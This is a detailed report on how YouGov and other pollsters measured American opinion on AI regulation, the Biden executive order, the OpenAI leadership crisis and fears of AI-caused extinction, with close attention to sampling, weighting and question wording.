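# YouGov's polling of Americans on AI, October to December 2023

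## The events of late 2023 and how YouGov measures American opinion

YouGov is a polling company that interviews people online. It started in Britain in 2000, came to the United States in 2006, and by 2023 was polling Americans on most weekdays. In the last quarter of that year, a few of its questions were about artificial intelligence. Within 24 days that quarter, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, governments met in England to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and then reinstated him. Much of what circulates as American opinion on those events comes from other pollsters, and some of it comes from an advocacy group that had hired YouGov earlier in the year.

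### The order, the summit and the dismissal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but it also placed requirements directly on developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was above public estimates for any model existing at the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

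The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration there. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the risks together.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told him in a video meeting at noon, and that the company named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, who was to step down as board chair but remain president, quit the same day. Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees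 threatened to follow him there. Overnight on 21–22 November, the company announced that he would return under a new board.

### From the panel to the percentage

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys and earn points they can exchange for small sums. Any adult living in the United States may join, but members do not choose their surveys. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company first chooses the population it wants to describe, usually all adults or all adult citizens, and determines its make-up by age, gender, race, education and voting behaviour. It then invites panel members who, as a group, have the same make-up. If more members qualify than it needs, it also considers how recently each one took a survey and how reliably they respond to invitations. Afterwards it removes respondents who rushed or contradicted themselves.

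In a probability sample, the pollster draws people or addresses at random, so everyone has a known chance of selection and the theory behind the margin of error applies directly. With an opt-in panel, the pollster has to use other methods to make the sample resemble the population.

One such method is sample matching, which YouGov (2024) describes as a way to get a representative sample from a pool that was not randomly drawn. YouGov starts with a list that represents the whole population, such as the records of the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and draws a random sample from it. Instead of interviewing these people, YouGov looks for a respondent of similar age, race, education and so on for each of them, and uses that respondent's answers. It can interview more people than it needs and keep the closest matches. In a 2018 survey for the Centre for the Governance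 of AI, then at Oxford, it matched 2,387 respondents down to 2,000, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of such polls.

YouGov then weights the sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until it matches the population on chosen traits. The correction can be large. In The Economist/YouGov (2023) poll of 18–20 November, 1,323 of the 1,500 respondents (88%) were registered voters, but weighting reduced their share to 73%. The other 177 respondents therefore represented 27% of adult citizens, and each counted as about 2.3 people on average, compared with 0.8 for a registered voter. Individual weights ranged from 0.074 to 6.524, so the respondent with the largest weight counted about 88 times as much as the one with the smallest.

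For that poll, YouGov weighted respondents by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and party. For party, it used the last answer each respondent had given before November 2022 and weighted the sample to match its estimate of the split at that time (33% Democratic, 31% Republican). This should keep the sample's party balance from shifting when one party has a bad week and its supporters are less willing to say they support it.

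### Daily questions, the Economist poll and work for clients

YouGov polls Americans in several ways, the simplest of which is the daily question. On most weekdays YouGov puts at least one set of three topical questions to a large sample and publishes the final figures by the next weekday. Visitors to its website can also answer and watch a running tally, but the final figures include only people who were asked the questions in an ordinary YouGov survey. According to the general edition of YouGov's *Methodology*, this is because people with a particular interest in a topic are more likely to turn up on the website and skew the result. YouGov weights the final figures by age, gender, race, education and political party. For the Economist poll, it also weights by 2020 vote and voter registration.

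The results pages do not include any of this information. The page for YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a question about human extinction, gives the date (20 November), the number of adults surveyed (1,989) and the percentages. The account of how daily questions work therefore comes from the methodology page, which is undated and refers to the 2024 election, so practice in 2023 may have differed in some details.

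YouGov asks these questions in sets, so an earlier question can influence the answers to a later one. YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the same extinction question in April 2023, when it was the third of three. That set also included a question about a six-month pause in AI development, which followed a message arguing for the pause, as AI Impacts points out. The web address of the November version ends in a 3, so it too was probably last in its set, but its page does not show the earlier questions.

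The Economist/YouGov poll, which The Economist sponsors and YouGov conducts at regular intervals, is a much longer questionnaire for about 1,500 adult citizens. For this poll, YouGov publishes a statement of method with the toplines, the results for the whole sample. YouGov published 77 questions from the poll of 18–20 November and recorded another 46 as "not reported" in the last line of the method statement. YouGov may therefore have asked about AI even if the published toplines include no question about it.

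YouGov also runs polls for paying sponsors, who can commission a whole survey or buy space on a shared one. YouGov's *US Omnibus Surveys* offers next-day results from a daily sample of at least 1,000 adults, with no minimum number of questions. The interviewing may be as careful as for YouGov's own polls, but sponsors have a say in the questions. They also decide whether and how to publish the answers, so a sponsor with a cause can release only the findings that suit it.

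### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample of 1,500 people and an answer near 50%, where the range is widest, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.025,

or about ±2.5 points. For its poll of 18–20 November YouGov reported ±3.2 points, "adjusted for weighting". Weighting makes a sample less precise, because the result leans on fewer people than took part. The design effect expresses the loss as the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. Variance goes with the square of the margin, so here it is (3.2 / 2.53)², or about 1.6. Dividing 1,500 by 1.6 gives an effective sample of about 940: the poll had roughly the precision of a simple random sample of that size.

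The weights provide a check on the margin. A standard approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish puts the design effect at one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation when their mean is one. YouGov reported a standard deviation of 0.791, which gives a design effect of 1.63 and an effective sample of about 920. That sample size again gives a margin of ±3.2. It differs from 940 only because the published margin is rounded.

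YouGov reported a smaller margin of error for registered voters (±3) than for the full sample, although there were fewer of them. This is probably because their weights varied less. Most subgroups have a larger margin than the full sample. For example, a party with about 500 respondents and the full sample's design effect would have a margin of around ±5.5 points. The margin for a change between two polls is also larger than for a single figure, at about ±4.5 points if each poll has a margin of ±3.2.

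YouGov does not give a margin of error on its daily question pages. For the 1,989 adults surveyed on 20 November, simple random sampling would give a margin of ±2.2 points. If weighting reduces precision as much as it does in the Economist poll, which is a guess, the margin is closer to ±2.8 points.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. YouGov lists other sources of error: question wording, answers that people give to look better, and differences between groups in their willingness to take surveys. Weighting cannot correct for a difference in a trait that the weights do not include. For example, people who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, education and party. If so, their views of AI could differ too, in a direction that is hard to predict. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would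 not reduce this bias.

### Who ran which poll

Confusion over who asked which poll questions mostly concerns the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023 and that argues for strict regulation of AI. AIPI commissions polls as part of this advocacy, and has written that the field lacks an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". YouGov ran polls for AIPI that summer. AIPI's *Majority of voters support government policies on AI* names YouGov as the firm behind its first poll, in July, and AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* names YouGov as the firm behind the September poll. AI Impacts identifies the September pollster more precisely as YouGov Blue, a YouGov unit that serves Democratic and progressive clients.

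The arrangement changed with the poll on the executive order, which AIPI conducted itself using Lucid, an online marketplace that supplies respondents from many panels. The details are at the end of the AI Policy Institute's announcement, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's*. AIPI published its poll on the OpenAI affair as *New Poll*, where it mentioned "online respondents" but did not name a firm.

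The published margins of error hint that YouGov did not conduct the OpenAI poll. AIPI reported ±3.3 and ±3.2 points for the two YouGov polls, ±3.8 for the Lucid poll and ±3.9 for the OpenAI poll, although the later samples were larger. These margins imply design effects of about 1.1 and 1.2 for the YouGov polls, 1.7 for the Lucid poll and nearly 2 for the OpenAI poll. If AIPI allowed for weighting each time, which its releases do not make clear, the OpenAI poll looks more like the Lucid poll than the YouGov polls. This evidence is circumstantial, and neither autumn poll should be cited as YouGov's.

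YouGov's own record for the quarter contains two daily questions on AI, the extinction question and YouGov's *Do you think that advancements in AI (artificial intelligence) technology, which allow* (2023), which is about hyper-realistic images. The table below lists these with the AIPI polls and three rounds of the Economist poll: the November one already described, The Economist/YouGov (2023) of 28–31 October and The Economist/YouGov (2023) of 11–14 November. The last two are included because YouGov conducted them around the time of the events, though it is not known whether they included questions about AI. The table also includes a poll from AP-NORC (2023) for comparison, whose panel, unlike YouGov's, is recruited by random sampling of addresses.

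| Fieldwork, 2023 | Sponsor | Fieldwork firm | Population | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July | AI Policy Institute | YouGov | Voters | 1,001 |
| 2–6 September | AI Policy Institute | YouGov | Voters | 1,118 |
| 19–23 October | University of Chicago Harris School and AP-NORC | AP-NORC Center | Adults | 1,017 |
| 27 October | None (daily question) | YouGov | Adults | 5,664 |
| 28–31 October | The Economist | YouGov | Adult citizens | 1,500 |
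| October, days not given | AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute, on Lucid | Registered voters | 1,132 |
| 11–14 November | The Economist | YouGov | Adult citizens | 1,500 |
| 18–20 November | The Economist | YouGov | Adult citizens | 1,500 |
| 20 November | None (daily question) | YouGov | Adults | 1,989 |
| 29–30 November | AI Policy Institute | Not named | Registered voters | 1,238 |

AI Impacts is the source for the month of AIPI's poll on the executive order. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so unless the listed month is inexact, AIPI either ran the poll very quickly or based its questions on advance reports. Ipsos, another large polling company, also asked Americans about the order, in *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*. No YouGov question on the order or on the Bletchley Park summit has been found.

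The AI Impacts list, which its editors last updated in January 2024, has seven surveys by YouGov, alone or with The Economist, between January and August 2023 and none after that. This gap is better evidence that the list had fallen behind than that YouGov had lost interest, because the list omits both daily questions in the table and has no entry from any pollster for November or December.

The interview dates also limit what we can conclude from some of the answers. Two of the four days of interviewing in the late October round came before Biden signed the order. The 18–20 November round began the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and ended before he got his job back, so YouGov asked people for their opinion of him while he was out of the job.

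## Regulation: the executive order and the Bletchley Park summit

No YouGov question to Americans about the executive order or the Bletchley Park summit has been found, either among its daily questions for 30 October to 3 November or in the next two rounds of the Economist poll. The Economist/YouGov poll of 5–7 November was a likely place for one, since interviewing began three days after the summit ended. Its published questions cover Gaza, Ukraine, a possible government shutdown, prices and the presidential race, but not AI, though YouGov did not report another 49 questions. Respondents also chose the most important issue from a list of 15, but they could not choose AI because the list did not include technology.

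The Economist/YouGov poll of 11–14 November mentioned AI only in connection with Hollywood. YouGov described the recent strikes by film and television writers and actors as disputes over pay, working conditions and the use of AI, and asked which side people favoured. The writers had the support of 46% and the studios 13%, with 41% not sure. For the actors the split was 42% to 15%. These answers probably reflect views of unions more than opposition to AI in film-making. In the same poll, 51% of respondents viewed unions favourably, and 45% sided with striking car workers against their employers in a question that did not mention AI.

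### YouGov's readings before and after the order

YouGov did ask Americans about regulation earlier in 2023 and again in spring 2024. The table below lists four such questions, two of which it asked on behalf of AIPI.

| Fieldwork | Sponsor | Subject of the question | In favour | Against | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 May 2023 | The Economist | How far government should regulate AI | 72% (35% heavily, 37% somewhat) | 8% (not at all) | 21% not sure |
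| 18–21 July 2023 | AIPI | A federal agency to regulate the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 30% not sure |
| 2–6 September 2023 | AIPI | A government organisation to audit AI | 64% | 14% | 22% neither |
| 19–21 March 2024 | None stated | Whether the technology industry should be more or less regulated | 58% (more) | 8% (less) | 20% no change, 14% not sure |

The May figures come from Science & Enterprise (2023), a news site that reported the Economist poll. Most Democrats (79%) and Republicans (73%) wanted at least some regulation. Older people were more likely to want heavy regulation (41% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 27% of those under 30). Most people who used AI also wanted regulation, with 35% wanting heavy regulation and another 49% wanting some.

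The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gives the July result on a federal agency. The September question comes from a poll in which the AI Policy Institute also found that 73% wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from their technology (11% did not) and 77% supported a law requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI.

YouGov's figures of 72% support in May 2023, before the executive order, and 58% in March 2024, after it, are not evidence that support fell, because they come from different questions. In May, YouGov asked how much regulation there should be, and "somewhat" covers almost any law. The March question, from YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), was about change from the present level. Someone who wanted AI somewhat regulated and thought Biden's order had achieved that could answer "somewhat regulated"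 in May and "no change" in March without having changed their mind. Despite the survey's title, the March question also covered the whole technology industry, including social media and online shopping.

AIPI's two questions also differ from the others because each proposed a particular body, and a person can want rules without wanting a new agency. The samples differ too, since AIPI polled voters and the March survey covered all adult citizens.

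The change of question may also explain why the parties look further apart in March, when 70% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation of the technology industry. That gap was 17 points, compared with six in May. Republicans who accept some regulation of AI may still not want more of it from a Democratic administration. But this is only a guess, because each party's figure in March has a margin of error of roughly seven points and the two questions covered different subjects. To measure the effect of the executive order, YouGov would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it.

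### AIPI's poll on the order

The most quoted figure on the order comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose poll of registered voters found 69% in favour and 15% against. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents, which implies support in the high seventies among Democrats if the three groups were of similar size. Quartz reported 68%, citing AIPI's latest survey. The difference is trivial, but AIPI's own figure is preferable. Quartz also described the registered voters as "Americans", although more than a quarter of adult citizens are not registered to vote.

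AIPI's announcement summarises the questions but does not reproduce them or the text that respondents read first. That text must have influenced the answers a good deal, because AIPI polled at around the time of the signing, when few respondents can have known much about the order beyond what AIPI told them. The 69% is therefore best read as support for AIPI's account of the order. AIPI must have described at least some of the order's provisions, before or after the main question, because the announcement ranks them by popularity, with testing requirements, disclosure of AI use and a ban on training powerful models without the public's knowledge at the top.

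Some of the other results depend on the alternative AIPI offered. When it asked which was more important, 71% chose restricting potentially dangerous capabilities and 15% chose wider access and lower prices for consumers, although the order did not require that choice. Similarly, 71% thought that testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and should be stronger, while 10% thought such requirements unduly restricted companies. A respondent who approved of the requirements as they stood would have had trouble with either answer. The question about the government's overall role was fairer because it had a middle option. On that question, 75% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much.

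AIPI, which designed the poll, supported the order and campaigns for strict regulation. This does not make the figures false, and AIPI's announcement links to full toplines and to breakdowns by group. But no opponent of the order seems to have run a poll for comparison.

### Ipsos on the order's provisions

Ipsos, which has no declared position on AI policy, polled people on the order's contents a week after the signing. It interviewed 1,120 adults online on 7–8 November for its Consumer Tracker, a regular survey that it publishes itself. Ipsos (2023) asked how far people supported or opposed each of "several proposed policy initiatives around AI", without naming Biden or the order.

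| Proposal (shortened) | Support | Of which strongly | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and tests for safe AI systems | 76% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Standards for detecting AI-generated content | 73% | 42% | 12% | 15% |
| Bipartisan data privacy legislation | 73% | 46% | 13% | 15% |
| Guidance to prevent discrimination by algorithms | 71% | 40% | 13% | 15% |
| Working with other nations on safe AI | 71% | 34% | 15% | 14% |
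| Reducing harm and increasing benefits for workers | 69% | 37% | 13% | 18% |
| Best practices for AI in criminal justice | 60% | 28% | 21% | 19% |
| Responsible use of AI in healthcare | 59% | 27% | 23% | 18% |
| Easier entry for skilled immigrants in AI | 54% | 19% | 28% | 18% |
| More federal funding for AI research | 48% | 19% | 36% | 16% |

Leaving out the president's name was sensible, because many people would otherwise have answered according to what they thought of him. But it also means that the poll did not measure support for the order. Republicans who approved of safety tests might have been less supportive if told that Biden had ordered them. Ipsos nevertheless reported strong bipartisan support for "Biden's executive order on AI" in its headline.

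The descriptions are also flattering and closely follow the White House's summary of the order. It is hard to oppose tests that make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy" or a privacy law that protects "especially kids". Support was lowest for the two proposals with an obvious cost or group of beneficiaries. Research funding also divided the parties, with 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans in favour. Ipsos did not mention what the other proposals might cost or who would have to comply with them.

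Ipsos also left out the order's strongest provision, the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. AIPI's question about testing and monitoring came closer to covering it. Both polls therefore show that most people like the idea of safety testing, but they are not two independent measures of support for the order.

Neither pollster's published results show how many people had heard of the order. The same Ipsos survey measured familiarity with six recent news stories, including the new Speaker of the House, the World Series and the last Beatles song, which 36% said they were familiar with, but the order was not among them. Sixty-eight percent said they were at least somewhat familiar with the concept of AI, much the same as in the two previous rounds in October, so the order and the summit had no visible effect on that figure.

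The closest available measure of American opinion on the summit is an Ipsos question about working with other nations on AI. Ipsos asked it five days after the summit ended, and more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans were in favour. Ipsos mentioned the summit in its commentary but not in the question, so the result shows that Americans supported international cooperation on AI in general. It does not show what they thought of the Bletchley declaration or whether they knew about it.

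### How wording changed support for a pause

YouGov's polling on a pause in AI development better shows how much a question's wording can matter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. On 3 April YouGov asked 20,810 adults about it in a daily question, *More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter calling on* (2023). YouGov mentioned the leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" and then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

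YouGov also asked three other versions of the question. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that later repeated the exercise, reports that 58% to 61% of respondents to these versions supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. Support was therefore 8 to 11 points higher on the daily question. That question had more than 20,000 respondents and a margin of error under one point, so its sampling error explains almost none of the gap.

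The long list of experts does not fully explain the higher support in the daily question. One of the three other versions also mentioned more than 1,000 signatories and still got no more than 61%. Another briefly stated the case against a pause and got 60%, with 21% opposed, so the counter-argument made hardly any difference. The quoted warning about humanity may have contributed to the higher support in the daily question, as may the questions asked before it. Identifying the cause would require an experiment that changed one element at a time.

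Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording in its own survey in April, saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It estimated support at 51%, opposition at 25% and neutrality at 20%, with 4% who did not know. Rethink Priorities suggests that the more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The neutral answer option could also explain it, since people with a mild preference may choose it. Rethink Priorities also sampled differently, recruiting 2,444 usable respondents through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and using a statistical model to project their answers onto the adult population.

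The AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports a similar result for a pause imposed by law, with about half of voters in support and about a quarter opposed. In all these versions supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, but measured support could be 51% or 69%, depending on who asked and how.

Polls can get different results even when their questions are worded almost identically. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and estimated 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Public opinion may have shifted in between, as AI was much in the news, but the two surveys also used different samples and methods.

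Support for a federal agency was almost the same in the Monmouth poll (55%) as in YouGov's July poll for AIPI (56%), but opposition was 41% in Monmouth's and 14% in AIPI's. Only 4% gave no opinion in the Monmouth poll, while 30% in AIPI's said they were unsure. The ratio of support to opposition was 1.3 to 1 in the Monmouth poll and 4 to 1 in AIPI's. A pollster can get a much higher ratio by making it easy for lukewarm opponents to say they are unsure.

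### European rules and doubts about the regulator

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,222 people on 13 December, days after EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. Respondents first read about the act's tiered approach to different uses of AI and its testing requirements for "foundational" models, large models that other products build on. The act was supported by 48% and opposed by 13%, while 39% took neither side. AIPI's *Poll* reported that the public supported the act "by nearly a 4:1 margin", although supporters fell just short of a majority.

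More people, 64%, thought the United States needed similar regulation. Support for the EU law may have been lower because many Americans felt it was none of their business. AIPI's summary of the question also ties the American rules to "prioritizing safety over speed", which would have made a yes more likely if respondents saw it. A larger share, 73%, agreed that the United States is a leader in technology and should therefore lead in setting the rules. That statement combines praise for the country with a policy, so someone who agreed only with the praise had no good way to answer.

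In the same poll, 64% supported an emergency government power to shut down the riskiest AI research, and 16% opposed it. AIPI did not name a fieldwork firm, and it described the respondents as "U.S. adults" in one part of its announcement and "voters" in another. The stated margin of error is ±4.2 points, which is wide for a sample of that size and suggests heavy weighting. Like the autumn polls, this one has no apparent connection to YouGov.

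YouGov's own March 2024 survey asked about specific measures as well as the general question about the technology industry. Asked what Congress should do, 73% supported making companies regularly audit their algorithms for bias and discrimination, and 12% were opposed. Fewer, 60%, supported regulating the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, mortgages and health care, while 18% were opposed and 22% were not sure. Support was highest, at 86%, for a right to have companies delete one's personal data. YouGov did not mention costs or objections in these questions, so they have the same weakness as the Ipsos list.

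In the same survey, only 26% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, while 65% had not much or none. Since 58% wanted more regulation of the technology industry, at least 23% must have both wanted more regulation and doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively.

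## Risk: fear of human extinction and views of AI's effect on society

The executive order and the Bletchley declaration both dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. YouGov (2023) asked Americans about the most extreme of these in a daily question on 20 November, while Altman was out of his job. It asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The five answers got 18%, 25%, 24%, 23% and 11%.

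The answers run from very concerned to not sure, the same order as for an almost identical question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey from the following March. For the April 2023 version, YouGov described the first two figures as the very concerned and the somewhat concerned. In November, then, 43% of adults were concerned about extinction, 47% were not and 11% were not sure (the total is 101% because of rounding).

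The record lacks party and age figures for November, so the best guide to age is YouGov's poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023. In that poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. People who often used AI tools were more concerned (63%) than people who never did (37%). Age probably explains part of that gap. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), half of adults under 30 used AI at least weekly, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over. Politics made little difference in 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

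### Seven readings in three years

YouGov (2023) had used the same wording in April. From 2024, it spelled out "artificial intelligence (AI)" and asked the question of adult citizens as part of longer surveys. The table combines respondents who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Concerned | Difference from November 2023 | Margin for that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
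| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | +3 | ±2.9 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | | |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | −4 | ±4.7 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −7 | ±4.7 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | −6 | ±4.7 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 0 | ±4.8 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | ±4.7 |

The November 2023 figure has a margin of error of about ±2.8 points, if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the Economist poll. The March 2025 figure has a margin of ±3.8. Because each poll has its own chance error, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(2.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 4.7 points.

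By this test, concern was lower in late 2024 (36%) and in March 2025 than in November 2023. The readings for March 2024, June 2025 and spring 2026 differ from November 2023 by no more than chance could explain. The fall from April to November 2023 is borderline. Each total is the sum of two rounded figures, so the unrounded difference between the two samples could be as small as one point.

Concern rose again after March 2025. YouGov (2025) reported a six-point increase by June, only just above the margin of error (±5.5). By the time of YouGov's *AI* (2026), the increase was eight points, well outside the margin (±5.4). Concern therefore fell about ten points from its April 2023 level, then almost returned to it, but its make-up changed. Later in 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up 19 points from 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%.

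The clearest change between April and November 2023 was in the share of people who were not at all concerned, which rose from 17% to 23%, more than twice the margin of error of ±2.4 points. Question order could partly explain the rise, since people in the April poll had just answered the question about a pause.

YouGov tried to remove this influence in its poll of 7–11 April. It moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only among people who had not already called extinction by AI impossible. The result was still 46%. This is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, the poll now began by asking how likely the end of humanity was, which could have made people more worried.

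The apparent four-point fall in concern between November 2023 and March 2024 mostly reflects a rise in the share of people who were "not sure", from 11% to 16%. Among those who gave an opinion, 48% were concerned in November and 47% in March.

### Why the November poll cannot show the effect of the OpenAI crisis

The poll of 20 November cannot show whether the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman changed concern about extinction, because the previous poll was taken seven months earlier and the next four months later. Concern might have been 40% on 16 November and risen to 43% because of the crisis, or it might have fallen from 46%. Other events since April could also have affected it, as leading AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, Biden had signed his order and governments had met at Bletchley Park. The result also does not show how many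 respondents had heard about the dismissal.

As with the executive order, YouGov would have needed one reading just before the dismissal and another just after, with the question at the same point in the questionnaire. Pollsters could not have foreseen the dismissal, so the first reading would have had to come from a question YouGov was already asking every week or two. Such questions are rare. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes most AI surveys as snapshots and counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few exceptions.

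The samples would also have had to be larger. With a design effect of 1.6, a three-point change from 43% only reaches the margin of error if each poll has about 3,350 respondents:

1.96 × √(2 × 1.6 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 3,350) ≈ 0.03.

Even with samples that large, YouGov would miss a real three-point change about half the time.

Interviewing the same people twice is more efficient, because someone who is worried one week will probably be worried the next. The variance of the measured change is proportional to one minus the correlation between the two sets of answers. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.6, about 1,340 people would be enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used this design for a survey on AI. Of the 1,320 adults it interviewed in June and July, 1,241 had taken part in the previous round in February and March.

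YouGov has a standing panel and could do the same. It could then compare people who had followed the OpenAI story with people who had not. That would help separate the effect of the dismissal from that of other news that week, though people who follow technology news differ from those who don't in other ways.

### Concern and likelihood

People can worry about extinction even if they think the chance is tiny, because the loss would be total. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August, asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI ending the human race.

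Respondents could choose only three causes, so the 16% who chose AI excludes anyone who thought extinction by AI quite likely but three other causes likelier. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people think extinction by AI is likely. The limit may also be why fewer Democrats (12%) than Republicans (18%) chose AI, since 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The age pattern was the same as for concern, with 21% of adults under 30 choosing AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

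When YouGov asked about each cause separately in April 2023, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were concerned about it. The gap was wider for some other causes, such as an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about.

The 44% probably overstates how many people expect AI to cause extinction, because someone can answer "somewhat likely" without really expecting it. In March 2025, 60% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo that October, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central, a technology news site. Unless many people changed their minds between the two polls, at least a fifth of Americans thought both outcomes likely.

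The Argument, a magazine, got a lower figure when it polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

People can also support precautions against a danger that does not worry them much. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from 1–5 June, 55% agreed with the researchers' and executives' statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In spring 2026, fewer people were very concerned about extinction from AI (18%) than about misleading deepfakes (63%) or the loss of jobs (45%).

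Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in November. This is much higher than any of YouGov's figures, and 28 points above its spring one. The gap does not show that concern rose sharply over the summer, because Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with. Something can threaten human survival without ending the human race. In YouGov's later 2026 poll, even liberals, the more worried side, were less concerned than Americans overall in Quinnipiac's, at 61%.

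### Hyper-realistic images

YouGov's other daily question on AI that autumn, put to 5,664 adults on 27 October, was whether advances in AI that allow the creation of "hyper-realistic images" were overall a good or a bad thing for society (YouGov, 2023). The answers split 31%, 34% and 34%. YouGov had asked the same question in its June survey and listed the answers as good thing (25%), bad thing (39%) and not sure (36%). If the October answers are in the same order, 31% thought the technology good, 34% thought it bad and 34% were not sure.

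Opinion had therefore become more favourable since June. The rise in "good" and the fall in "bad" both exceed their margins of error of about three points. But the June respondents were adult citizens who had just answered a series of other questions about AI, including whether it would lead to job losses, and this may have made them more critical.

The large undecided group is not surprising, since in June only 42% said they had ever seen a realistic AI-generated image of a person, and 20% had used a website to produce an AI-generated photo. People were more decided when YouGov later asked about a particular use. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 63% said AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures, and 18% said they should.

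### AI's effect on society

YouGov has asked two questions about AI's effect on society as a whole. In one, it asks people to describe the "overall effects" of AI and of other technologies such as the internet. In the other, it asks what they think AI's effects "will be".

| Fieldwork | "Overall effects": positive | "Overall effects": negative | "Will be": positive | "Will be": negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
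| 1–5 June 2023 | 29% | 35% | | |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 26% | 36% | 27% | 42% |
| 18–21 March 2024 | | | 29% | 44% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 28% | 35% | 34% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | | | 29% | 40% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | | | 26% | 47% |
| 8–10 January 2026 | | | 26% | 49% |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | 29% | 43% | | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | | | 31% | 46% |

YouGov twice asked the same people both questions, and each time the "will be" question got six points more negative answers than the "overall effects" question. Comparing the 35% from June 2023 ("overall effects") with the 49% from January 2026 ("will be") therefore overstates the rise. Negative answers to the "overall effects" question rose by eight points between June 2023 and early 2026, when YouGov asked about AI alongside a longer list of technologies.

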